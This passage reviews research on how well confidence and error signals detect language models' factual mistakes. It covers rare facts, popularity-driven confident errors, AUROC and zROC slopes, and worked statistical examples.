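The July slopes on corrected marks are the most reliable of the published values. They support the fairly modest claim that Mistral's right answers vary more than its wrong ones, while Llama-3-8B-Base's wrong answers vary more than its right ones. Mistral's slope is below 1 in every analysis, and Llama-3-8B-Base's is above 1 in every analysis except the regression on sparse bins. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's slope is always below 1 but reaches 0.94 on Natural Questions, close to the slope of 1 that equal spreads would give. Gemma's slope is about 1.01 on one question set and 1.18 on the other, so it cannot be a fixed property of the model.

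In the July study, the confidence intervals for the slopes of the three original models on TriviaQA exclude 1, but this is not conclusive. The intervals come from resampling the answers and repeating the same analysis, so they show how much the slope would vary with other questions of the same kind. They leave out the uncertainty from the choice of bins or fitting method, which in March changed one slope by 0.39.

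A paper that reports a slope should also report the AUROC, the area implied by d_a, the number of right and wrong answers in each bin, and the range of false-alarm rates the points cover. Re-estimating the slope with different bins or a different fitting method shows whether it stays on the same side of 1. To test whether the zROC is curved, a researcher can add a squared term to the regression, as Arndt and Reder did, instead of relying on R². Fitting separate slopes for easier and harder questions would show how much of the difference in spread comes from pooling them.

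With language models, a researcher can record the log-probability of every answer and plot the two distributions. This check is impossible with people, because nobody can observe their memory strength directly. The plot would show a long tail or a second peak, whereas a single slope can hide a mixed population of errors. If the slope, the plot and the hit rates at strict thresholds conflict, a developer should rely on the hit rates, because they do not depend on the shape of either distribution.

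## Whether the error signal weakens on rare facts

An ROC curve drawn from a whole question set mixes facts that appear thousands of times in a model's training text with facts that appear once or never. The error signal could look good on this mixture and still fail on obscure questions, where models make most of their mistakes. Researchers can check this by grouping questions by how rare their facts are and drawing a separate curve for each group. Few studies have done this with answers marked right or wrong, so much of the evidence comes from related problems, such as low-resource languages and rare words.

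### How researchers measure rarity

The most direct measure of a fact's rarity is how often it appears in the model's training text. Most developers keep that text private, so researchers usually count something public instead.

One substitute is the number of page views a Wikipedia article receives. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) added up the views of the two entities a fact connects, such as a musician and a country. Page views are easy to obtain, but they measure how many people read about a subject, whereas what a model learns depends on how much people have written about it.

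Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, used two other counts: sitelinks, the number of Wikipedia pages in different languages attached to an entity, and co-occurrence, the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both the question entity and the answer entity. They asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. Co-occurrence correlated more strongly with accuracy than the popularity of either entity did, when they tested each of the three measures with the other two held constant.

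The basketball questions show why the popularity of one entity can be misleading, since a city can be famous even if few people have written that a particular player was born there. Among the questions ChatGPT answered correctly, the median player had 9 sitelinks and the median birthplace had 132, but the median number of documents mentioning both was 3.

Researchers can count how often a model saw an entity mentioned in training if the training corpus is open. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) trained 12 small models on English Wikipedia and labelled which entity each mention refers to. A text search for "Buffalo" can confuse the city with the football team, and it can miss sentences that call the team "the Bills". In deeper searches, as few as 27% of the passages found by text search concerned the right entity, compared with more than 97% of those found with the labelled index.

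### Why accuracy falls with rarity

Gottesman and colleagues tested their models and several others on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. The table compares accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those whose question and answer entities often appear together.

| Model | All questions | Frequently co-occurring entities |
|---|---|---|
| LMEnt | 7.4% | 66% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.7% | 67% |
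| OLMo-1B | 10.4% | 66% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 13.9% | 74% |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 14.9% | 73% |

SmolLM answers twice as many questions correctly as LMEnt overall, but leads by only 7 points on frequent pairs. Gottesman and colleagues attribute most of the difference between LMEnt and the two best models to rare facts that their own models fail to recall. All five models are tiny by current standards. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall increases with model size and topic frequency, so a larger model can recall rarer facts.

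A larger model still has a long tail of rare facts to learn, because topic frequencies are extremely uneven. *Predictable Confabulations* describes them with Zipf's law, under which a topic's frequency is proportional to its rank raised to a negative power. The paper estimates an exponent of about −1.23 from scholarly concepts, which means the thousandth most common topic appears about one five-thousandth as often as the most common.

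A model can also fail to recall a rare fact it has learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages with those from the least-visited fifth. It measures the share of facts each model has encoded and the share of those encoded facts the model can recall. In 10 of 13 models, the gap between popular and rare facts was substantially larger for recall than for encoding. The exceptions were three sizes of Gemma 3.

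A model that never stored a fact has nothing to compare its guess with, but if it stored the fact and cannot recall it, some trace of the fact might still affect the error signal.

### The bound from facts seen once

Kalai and colleagues derive their lower bound on errors for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no pattern predicts. In their mathematical model, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others, with only one way to write it. The training text contains no errors, and future questions follow the same distribution as the training questions. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

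err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the model's error rate and *N* is the number of training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by *N*. |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for a birthday.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the share of training examples to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E| with the share of its own outputs that exceed the same threshold.

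By Alan Turing's estimate, the singleton rate, which is the share of a sample made up of things seen only once, approximates the chance that the next draw will be something new. If a fifth of the birthday records are for people who appear only once, roughly a fifth of future birthday questions will be about people who do not appear at all. The model can only guess those birthdays, and it will almost always be wrong.

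The familiar version of the bound, in which a 20% singleton rate implies an error rate of at least 20%, leaves out the correction terms. Before subtracting δ, the full formula gives about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million.

A model can avoid the bound by replying "I don't know" to everything, but that would make it badly calibrated and δ large. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can increase δ, so the bound does not directly predict the error rate of a finished chatbot.

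The theorem also does not limit how well a signal can detect the errors. A model could memorise every birthday in its training text and spread its probability evenly over all 365 dates for everyone else. It would give memorised birthdays a probability of 1 and its guesses 1/365. Over all questions, its AUROC would be almost perfect, even if it got a fifth of them wrong. Among people whose birthdays were not in the text, every answer would have the same probability, so the AUROC would be 0.5 and the signal could not identify the occasional correct guess.

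### Three changes and their signatures

Suppose a model gets 60% of common questions right, with an AUROC of 0.80 and a zROC slope of 1, but only 20% of rare questions right. The lower accuracy on rare questions is compatible with a loss of sensitivity, an unchanged ROC, or a change of slope in either direction. The table shows what a researcher would measure in each case if both distributions are normal.

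| | Base accuracy | AUROC | zROC slope | Right answers kept when 5% of errors pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 60% | 0.80 | 1.0 | 33% |
| Rare facts, lower sensitivity | 20% | 0.66 | 1.0 | 15% |
| Rare facts, same ROC | 20% | 0.80 | 1.0 | 33% |
| Rare facts, higher slope | 20% | 0.80 | 1.3 | 23% |
| Rare facts, lower slope | 20% | 0.80 | 0.7 | 45% |

Accuracy on rare facts is the same in all four rows. The AUROC reflects the loss of sensitivity but not the change of slope. With a slope of 1.3, the signal varies more for wrong answers than for right ones, and more wrong answers have very high signals. A threshold strict enough to exclude those errors also rejects many right answers.

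Even if the ROC curve stays the same, a developer may need a different threshold for rare facts, as the example of 100 answers showed.

### How pooling misleads

A good AUROC on a mixed set of questions can come entirely from the difference between common and rare facts. For example, in a set of 100 common and 100 rare questions, a signal that is high for every common question and low for every rare one could have a good AUROC without separating correct from incorrect answers within either group.

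| | Right | Wrong | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common questions | 80 | 20 | High |
| Rare questions | 20 | 80 | Low |

The pooled AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher signal than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counted as half. The probability that the right answer is about a common fact and the wrong answer about a rare one is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the right answer then has the higher signal. The opposite combination has a probability of 0.04 and adds nothing. In the remaining 0.32, both answers come from the same group and tie, which adds 0.16. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, even though it is 0.5 within each group.

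The problem can be even harder to see when the signal is partly useful. Suppose the signal has an AUROC of 0.80 among common questions, remains useless among rare ones, and still ranks every common answer above every rare one. Its pooled AUROC is then 0.85, the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found in published work on factual questions.

Real question sets contain similar shortcuts. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) reports that Llama-3-8B's accuracy in each subject area of ParaRel, a set of factual questions, was mostly close to 0% or 100%. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states can score well on such a set by recognising the subject area, without any information about whether the model knows the particular fact.

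Seo and colleagues therefore estimate how well a predictor could do from the question alone and subtract this from its full score. The remainder is their estimate of the model's knowledge of itself. It is only approximate, because the two contributions don't exactly add up, but the method shows when the question accounts for most of the score. They found that predictors that relied heavily on cues in the question often failed on new kinds of questions.

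Comparing answers within a rarity band removes much of this problem. A band of obscure facts may still mix easy questions, such as the country of a little-known town, with hard ones, such as a little-known person's birthday. A signal that tracks question type would again have a good AUROC. The comparison is cleaner when every question in every band asks for the same kind of fact.

### Recognising a name and knowing a fact

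Tests that mix known names with fabricated ones produce some of the highest AUROC values, from 0.95 to 1.00. This signal is useful because a system should not answer questions about people who do not exist. But it detects whether a name is familiar, which, as the pooling example shows, may be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is correct. Familiarity is enough to catch errors about fabricated people because every factual answer about them is wrong. With a real but obscure basketball player, the model may recognise the name and still guess the player's birthplace.

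Recognition without recall can be measured with single words. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models definitions of 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words and asked for the word. They counted a failure only if the model missed the word in all 21 attempts. The models failed on 15% to 29% of the English words and 57% to 72% of the Chinese words, which were chosen to be harder.

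The models could still recognise most of the words they failed to produce when given four options. They recognised 11.2 of these words for every one they did not in English, and 4.9 in Chinese. Recognition is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can produce the answer.

The four-option test is somewhat generous, because a model can work out which option fits the definition. When Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a plausible but wrong one, the models chose the wrong one 28% to 41% of the time. They therefore used a stronger test, giving the model the first letter of the missing word. The letter raised success in English by 50 percentage points over another attempt without it, and the first character raised success in Chinese by 30 points. Many of the failures were probably failures of recall, as *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found for facts, although the letter may also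 help a model search for words that fit.

Every signal that Xia and colleagues computed from the models separated failed from successful naming, and two were available before the model produced any output. The models' stated confidence was no better than chance. It is encouraging for rare knowledge that the computed signals worked in a task where many answers are hard to reach. However, the study compared different words, so some of the separation may reflect how difficult each word is. It also left out proper names, which are the subject of most questions about rare facts.

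### Well-known and obscure people

In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison by popularity. They asked Qwen3-14B to write biographies and divided the people into three bands by monthly Wikipedia page views. A second model split each biography into claims. Zhang and colleagues then trained a probe to estimate each claim's uncertainty from Qwen's hidden states.

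| Monthly page views | Biographies | Claims | AUROC | Average error of the uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | 52 | 1,386 | 0.953 | 0.111 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 84 | 2,150 | 0.951 | 0.128 |
| Fewer than 10,000 | 64 | 1,416 | 0.937 | 0.137 |

The AUROC is only 0.016 lower for obscure people than for well-known ones, and the difference could be due to chance. Assuming about 30% of the claims in each band count as uncertain, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.01 if all claims were independent. Claims from the same biography are not independent, so the actual standard error is larger.

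The main limitation is that the AUROC measures how well the probe separates claims labeled "certain" from those labeled "uncertain", rather than true claims from false ones. To label a claim, Zhang and colleagues generated 20 more biographies of the same person and ignored those that did not address the claim. They labeled it uncertain if at least half of the remaining biographies contradicted it. If Qwen repeats the same false birthplace every time, the claim is labeled certain, and the AUROC is higher if the probe also rates it as certain.

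Human annotators checked 2,000 claims from all the kinds of text in the study and found that 8.6% of those labeled low-uncertainty were false and 22.3% of those labeled high-uncertainty were true. A model may consistently choose a popular wrong answer. If such repeated errors are more common in biographies of obscure people, the probe's ability to detect false claims could fall by much more than 0.016.

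The choice of test biographies also makes the bands more alike than they normally are. In the training data, the average uncertainty was 0.48 for obscure people and 0.16 for well-known ones. In the test set, which was balanced by uncertainty, the averages were 0.31 and 0.29. Balancing keeps a difference in error rates from dominating the comparison, but it also selects obscure people about whom Qwen is unusually consistent and well-known people about whom it is unusually inconsistent.

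Kadotani and colleagues measured performance in much finer popularity bands, but with a less informative score. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase 26,803 true sentences, then change one keyword in each to make it false. The same model then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation. Across 20 bands of page views, the share of false sentences it caught rose with popularity (rank correlation 0.57).

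A higher catch rate could mean that the model has better sensitivity or that it more readily calls sentences about famous subjects false. To tell which, Kadotani and colleagues would also need the share of true sentences that the model wrongly rejected in each band.

In the same study, asking the model to reason step by step raised the overall catch rate from 21.9% to 58.2%. The reported precision implies that the model also wrongly rejected 11% of true sentences, up from 4%. If accepting a true sentence is a hit, *d′* rose from about 1.0 to 1.4, and *c* rose from −1.27 to −0.50. At the old sensitivity, the stricter criterion alone would have raised the catch rate to about 50%, which is most of the improvement.

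The false sentences may also differ from the model's ordinary mistakes. When Kadotani and colleagues hid the changed keyword and asked the model to fill it in, the model reproduced the false word only 3.17% of the time. This is above the chance rate of 0.775% but is weak evidence that the model would have made the same errors without being asked to write something false.

### The same facts in other languages

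Asking a question in another language can make a fact harder for a model without changing the fact. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models had to name capitals, countries and official languages, with about 2,500 questions of each kind. For example, Llama-70B correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English and German, but answered wrongly in the other three languages. The study also included multiple-choice questions on science and the humanities in every language except Urdu.

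Datta and colleagues compared three error signals: a small neural network trained on the model's internal activity at the first token of its answer, semantic entropy, and a score for consistency across repeated answers. Accuracy fell sharply in the low-resource languages, but AUROC often fell several times less and was sometimes higher than in English. The neural network performed better than the signals based on repeated answers.

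This pattern is close to an unchanged ROC curve with lower base accuracy. Unlike the test on biographies, the study compares the signal with correct and incorrect answers, so it is stronger evidence that a signal can persist when a model gets many more questions wrong.

When Datta and colleagues trained the network only on English, it performed poorly on other languages, and it needed examples in the target language to work well. If rare facts behave the same way, a probe trained mostly on common facts may need labelled examples of rare ones, even if the hidden states contain the information.

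Part of the drop in accuracy may come from translation and marking. Human checks found about 90% of the sampled translations correct. The automatic marking agreed with human judgment in more than 95% of cases in English and more than 88% in the other languages. A more basic difference from rare facts is that the model may have learned a fact well from English text but have trouble recalling it when asked in Bengali. If a fact is rare in every language, the model may have no such knowledge for a signal to draw on.

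### Rare words

Average log-probability is a flawed error signal on rare facts because an unusual name or date is improbable as text even when it is right, as in Zhang and colleagues' example, "born in 1879 in Ulm". Sensitivity falls if rare wording lowers log-probability more for right answers than for wrong ones, which may happen because the model's wrong answers use more common names.

Research on grammar can separate these effects. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) contains pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "alters these dealerships" and "alters this dealerships". It has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 kinds of contrast in each of three word-frequency ranges. Words in the rarest range appear about 2 to 16 times per 100 million words. A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

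As the words became rarer, the average log-probability per word fell by 2.58 across the base models. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points between the most common and rarest ranges. The drop in probability affected both sentences in a pair, so it mostly cancelled out when they were compared. A log-probability threshold set with common words would reject many grammatical sentences with rare words, although comparing the two sentences in a pair would still identify the better one almost as often.

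Accuracy fell for contrasts that require knowledge of a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object, but not for contrasts that depend on visible word endings, such as singular and plural agreement. The median losses were 2.7 points for grammatical topics in syntax and 2.8 points for those in semantics. Knowing a fact about an obscure person is more like knowing a particular word than knowing a general rule, so the small average loss probably understates the risk for rare facts.

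*Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) reports a much larger effect on grammatical judgments. Low word frequency reduced the odds of a correct choice by a factor of about 4.6. At that rate, a model that was right on 90% of pairs with common words would be right on about 66% of pairs with rare words. Adding a system that retrieves stored text for the model would raise the 66% to about 76%. Retrieval made no detectable difference for common words.

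The disagreement means that resistance to rare words is not a general property of language models. Retrieval helped, which suggests that at least part of the loss came from weak knowledge of the rare words. Changing the threshold could not fix that part. Both studies test type 1 judgments about sentences, so neither directly measures how well a model monitors its own answers.

### The missing test of the zROC slope

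No published study appears to have fitted separate zROC slopes for common and rare facts, and Cacioli reports slopes only for whole question sets. The evidence from biographies and languages is limited to the AUROC, so it is unknown whether a strict threshold becomes less effective on rare facts even where the AUROC stays the same.

Cacioli's data are public, so a researcher could begin to test this without running any model. Sorting the 5,000 TriviaQA questions into five bands of 1,000, by how often the question and answer entities appear together in Wikipedia, would give an early indication of whether the AUROC or the slope changes with rarity. However, trivia questions differ in many ways besides rarity, and Wikipedia counts only approximate the counts in the models' training text.

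A better experiment would ask for one kind of fact, such as a person's birthplace, and vary only how often the facts appear in an open training corpus. Every question should have a complete list of accepted answers, and human markers should check a sample of answers from every frequency band. The researcher should also record the number of tokens in each answer, since models often split rare names into more tokens. Several error signals should be compared on the same answers.

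If rare facts have lower log-probabilities, using all the answers to set the boundaries between signal bins would put most rare answers into a few bins. That could distort the slope, as crowded bins did in Cacioli's March study. Setting the boundaries separately in each rarity band avoids the problem and does not alter the underlying ROC. The researcher can then apply one threshold to every band to find out whether the overall level of the signal has moved.

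Right answers are the scarce resource in the rare group. A standard approximation for the standard error of an AUROC of *A* is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_R − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_W − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_R · n_W)

where n_R and n_W are the numbers of right and wrong answers, Q₁ is A/(2 − A) and Q₂ is 2A²/(1 + A). With 100 right answers, 900 wrong ones and an AUROC of 0.80, the standard error is 0.027. Doubling the number of wrong answers leaves it at 0.027, because the estimate still depends on the same 100 right answers.

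Suppose the common group also has 1,000 questions, with 600 right answers, and the same AUROC. The difference in AUROC between the groups then has a standard error of 0.03, so a gap of less than about 0.06 would not be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.03, the researcher would need about 8,000 questions in each group, including 800 right answers about rare facts.

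Slopes are even harder to compare. With 1,000 questions in each group, the ratio of the rare group's slope to the common group's would have a standard error of about 9%, even if the evidence were normally distributed and the researcher could measure both spreads directly. Slopes of 1.00 and 1.15 would be statistically indistinguishable, and estimating them from a few bins would increase the uncertainty.

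## Why some wrong answers look like known facts

Models make confident mistakes about famous subjects as well as obscure ones. A model that has learned nothing about a person has to guess that person's birthplace, and it usually spreads its probability over many cities. But training text often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago, so a model may wrongly give Chicago as his birthplace. An error signal that reflects how strongly the model links an answer to the question will be about as high for this error as for a right answer. A stricter threshold therefore cannot filter out such errors without rejecting about the same proportion of right answers.

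### Associated and unassociated errors

Cheang and colleagues call an error *associated* if the model relied on what it had learned about the question's subject, and *unassociated* if it did not. They asked two base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of people listed in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each model completed 12,293 prompts.

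They sorted the errors by blocking the model's attention from the person's name. Attention is the mechanism that passes information from one token to later ones. They ran the prompt again with this block in place and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They counted an error as associated if blocking attention from the name changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer.

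| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's. A lower cutoff would raise these shares. The cutoff is an average, so some correct answers fall below it too, and an error that relies on the name only as much as those answers do counts as unassociated.

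Inside the models, associated errors closely resembled correct answers. By layer 25 of Llama's 32 layers, the hidden states for different correct answers pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 (1 means the same direction). Associated errors also averaged about 0.2, but unassociated errors averaged about 0.5. Cheang and colleagues explain that information about a particular person pushes each hidden state in its own direction. When the model has little such information, the hidden states stay close to what the prompt's wording produces.

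Some of this resemblance comes from the labelling, because associated errors were chosen because they depend on the name. It is more useful to test whether an error signal can distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for four signals.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
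| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Answer probability is no better than chance at detecting associated errors, and the probe is only moderately better. The results for unassociated errors look much stronger, but page views, which contain no information about the answer, detect them about as well as answer probability does. Much of the apparent success may therefore come from separating obscure people from famous ones, the pooling problem described in the previous section.

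The same overlap limits refusal training. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, 28% of those that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly. The trained model therefore did not distinguish associated errors from correct answers. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for new ones to only 33%.

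### Wrong answers and popularity

A misleading association may form because the training text often mentions the wrong answer, or often mentions it alongside the question's subject. Ni and colleagues tested both explanations with their questions about film directors, song performers and basketball players' birthplaces. They compared each wrong answer with the correct one by number of sitelinks and by number of Wikipedia documents that mention both the answer and the question's subject. The ranges below cover five open models.

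| Questions | Wrong answer has more sitelinks | Wrong answer co-occurs more often with the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 48–64% of errors | 5–10% of errors |
| Songs | 44–60% | 9–16% |
| Basketball | 69–79% | 33–47% |

Ni and colleagues conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the correct ones or more closely tied to the subject. The basketball results clearly support this. The evidence from films and songs is weaker, because wrong answers would be more popular than the correct ones about half the time even if popularity had no effect. On films, the wrong directors named by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) were less popular than the correct ones, with a median of 5 sitelinks compared with 21. On basketball, its wrong cities had a median of 186 sitelinks, compared with 75 for the correct ones. It also repeated cities so often that the number of distinct cities was only 13% of the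 number of wrong answers.

The link between association and confidence is more consistent. Ni and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. They then calculated the rank correlation between confidence and each popularity measure among wrong answers only, holding the other two measures constant.

| Questions | Co-occurrence of subject and answer | Popularity of the answer | Popularity of the subject |
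|---|---|---|---|
| Films (six models) | 0.18 to 0.50 | −0.11 to 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Songs (six models) | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| Basketball (three models) | −0.10 to 0.04 | −0.10 to 0.10 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

For films and songs, every model was more confident in a wrong answer when that answer often appeared alongside the subject. The effect was just as strong in larger Qwen2.5 models as in smaller ones. It disappeared for basketball, where so few documents mention both a player and a given city that the counts hardly differ between errors. Confidence instead rose slightly with the player's fame. It was also high overall, averaging 0.60 to 0.82 across six models that got only 4% to 35% of the basketball questions right.

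These are correlations, but a training experiment suggests that frequency is a cause. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) invented 50 pairs of people and continued training three models on facts about them. The two people in each pair shared some facts, but the training text linked each shared fact to one person more often than to the other. When a question mentioned a shared fact, the models favoured the person who had appeared with it more often, and this preference grew with the imbalance. It was about ten times as strong in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2.

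### What popularity adds to the error signal

If popularity inflates confidence in wrong answers, a developer could measure popularity and correct for its effect. Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network that used the language model's confidence and the three popularity measures to predict whether an answer was right. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.356 to 0.050.

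Most of this improvement does not depend on popularity. Isotonic regression, which relabels the confidence scale while keeping the answers in order, used confidence alone and lowered average confidence in wrong answers to 0.305, achieving 90% of the full reduction. Its calibration error was also slightly better, at 0.038. The original models were overconfident about nearly everything, and any method fitted to marked answers could correct this.

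The AUROC shows what popularity itself contributes.

| Inputs | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 0.356 | 0.839 |
| Neural network, confidence only | 0.052 | 0.840 |
| Neural network, confidence and co-occurrence | 0.050 | 0.877 |

Co-occurrence barely changes calibration but raises the AUROC by 0.037, because some wrong answers that ranked above right ones now rank below them. The gain was 0.031 when Ni and colleagues trained the network on one model's answers and tested it on another's, and 0.017 when they applied it to a different kind of question.

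Although co-occurrence makes models more confident in their errors, it still helps separate right answers from wrong ones, because right answers co-occur with the subject far more often. On films, the open models' right answers appeared with the subject in a median of 11 to 24 documents, and their wrong answers in a median of 0 or 1. Counting these documents is close to a crude fact-check against Wikipedia, so the gain does not show that the model has better access to its own errors. When the models estimated the popularity measures themselves, the share of answers that the best threshold classified correctly rose from 77.1% to only 79.0%, compared with 83.7% for the real counts.

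The remedy also helps least where facts are rarest. With all three measures, the share classified correctly rose by 9.5 points on films, 7.3 on songs and 3.1 on basketball. Average confidence in wrong basketball answers was 0.382, only slightly below the 0.388 from isotonic regression without popularity data.

### Popular options in multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice test lets a researcher change how popular the wrong answers are while keeping the question the same. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this for 12,210 questions in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. GPT-4o generated 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers measured their popularity by Wikipedia page views. One version of each question used three wrong options that were all more popular than the right one. Another used less popular options where enough were available, and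 a third used random ones.

The headline result is a strong negative correlation between being right and choosing a popular option, averaging −0.86 across 22 open models on one question set. The design produces much of this correlation. If every wrong option is more popular than the right one, any error means choosing a more popular option. For the same reason, the finding that the models chose a more popular option in 99.8% of their errors on facts they knew is weak evidence about the models. Comparing accuracy between versions is fairer.

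| Model | Random wrong options | More popular wrong options | Less popular wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Compared with random options, popular options did not lower the accuracy of the three small models, but they lowered that of the two commercial models by 6 to 7 points. Abdallah and colleagues point out that a famous name with little connection to the question can be easy to rule out. This could hide a tendency in the small models to choose popular options.

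In another version, the correct answer was "None of the above", and the wrong options were one very popular answer and two obscure ones. Models chose "None of the above" only 11% of the time and the popular option 34% of the time, leaving an average of 27.5% for each obscure option. Popularity had a modest effect here, much smaller than the models' tendency to choose a named answer over "None of the above".

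Confidence was of little use in detecting these errors. It averaged between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the chosen option was obscure or famous, while accuracy fell from 45% for obscure options to 3% for famous ones. The fall in accuracy is again partly due to the design, since few of the right answers were famous, but confidence should still have fallen with accuracy if it were a useful error signal.

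### Where the true answer ranks

When a model is confidently wrong, the correct answer may be its close second choice or may rank much lower. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined errors with an average token probability of at least 0.95. They found at least about ten times as many of these errors in instruction-tuned models as in the matching base models. The exact increase is uncertain because the paper's counts are inconsistent. For Qwen3-8B, the increase is 35-fold in one table and 10-fold in another.

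Researchers took 500 confident errors from each of two models and looked up where the true answer's first token ranked among all the tokens the model could have produced. The errors came from TriviaQA and PopQA, which has more obscure subjects.

| Model | Median rank, TriviaQA | Median rank, PopQA | Below rank 100, TriviaQA | Below rank 100, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 42 | 8% | 35% |
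| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 16 | 6% | 19% |

The correct answer was often among the model's leading candidates on TriviaQA but usually not on PopQA, so replacing a rejected PopQA answer with the model's second choice would seldom produce the right one. Even so, rank 42 is high in a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens. The model may have retained some trace of the fact, or it may rank common first names and other likely openings highly whatever the question. The two question sets also differ in ways other than rarity.

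Asking the model again rarely exposes these errors. About 68% of Mistral's confident errors stayed the same when Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 0.7. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples had an AUROC of only 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen.

For some signals, the overlap is only partial. Linear probes on Mistral's hidden states separated confident errors from confident right answers with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81, though some of that may come from detecting which kind of question was easier. Tong and colleagues got better results by removing from the question the phrase that most influenced a model's choice between two candidate answers, then measuring how the model's preference shifted. On questions about scientists where the model had the necessary knowledge, a classifier trained on these shifts reached 0.91, while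 semantic entropy reached 0.52 and hidden-state methods 0.57 to 0.73. The main version of the method needs a rival answer for comparison, which an ordinary closed-book question does not supply.

### A model with two populations of errors

The practical cost of these errors is easiest to see in a simple model. Suppose that a share *q* of all errors has exactly the same signal distribution as right answers, and that the other errors tend to have lower signals. At any threshold, the first group passes at the same rate as right answers, *H*. If the second group passes at a rate F_U, the overall false-alarm rate is

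F = qH + (1 − q)F_U

With a base accuracy of π, the share of accepted answers that are right is

accuracy = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

The best possible signal would reject every error in the second group, so that F_U is 0 and F is qH. *H* then cancels, which leaves

accuracy ≤ π / [π + (1 − π)q]

No threshold can exceed this ceiling, because a stricter one removes right answers and the errors that look like them in equal proportion. The ceiling depends heavily on base accuracy. If *q* is 0.2, the ceiling is 95% when the model would get 80% of the questions right and 56% when it would get 20% right.

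The AUROC gives little warning of the ceiling. It is an average over the two groups of errors:

AUROC = q/2 + (1 − q)A_U

where A_U is the AUROC for right answers against the second group. For Llama's answer probability in the study by Cheang and colleagues, *q* is 0.16 and A_U is 0.86, which gives 0.80. That is a typical published value, although the signal cannot detect about a sixth of the errors at all.

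### How the zROC bends

The zROC is a straight line in the Gaussian model, but it curves when the errors are a mixture of two groups. Suppose right answers and the lower group of errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, their means are 2 apart, and *q* is 0.2. The AUROC is then 0.84.

| H | F | zROC slope at this point | Accuracy when π = 0.8 | Accuracy when π = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
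| 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.11 | 84% | 25% |
| 0.93 | 0.43 | 1.28 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.69 | 0.19 | 1.57 | 94% | 47% |
| 0.31 | 0.07 | 1.53 | 95% | 54% |
| 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.30 | 95% | 55% |

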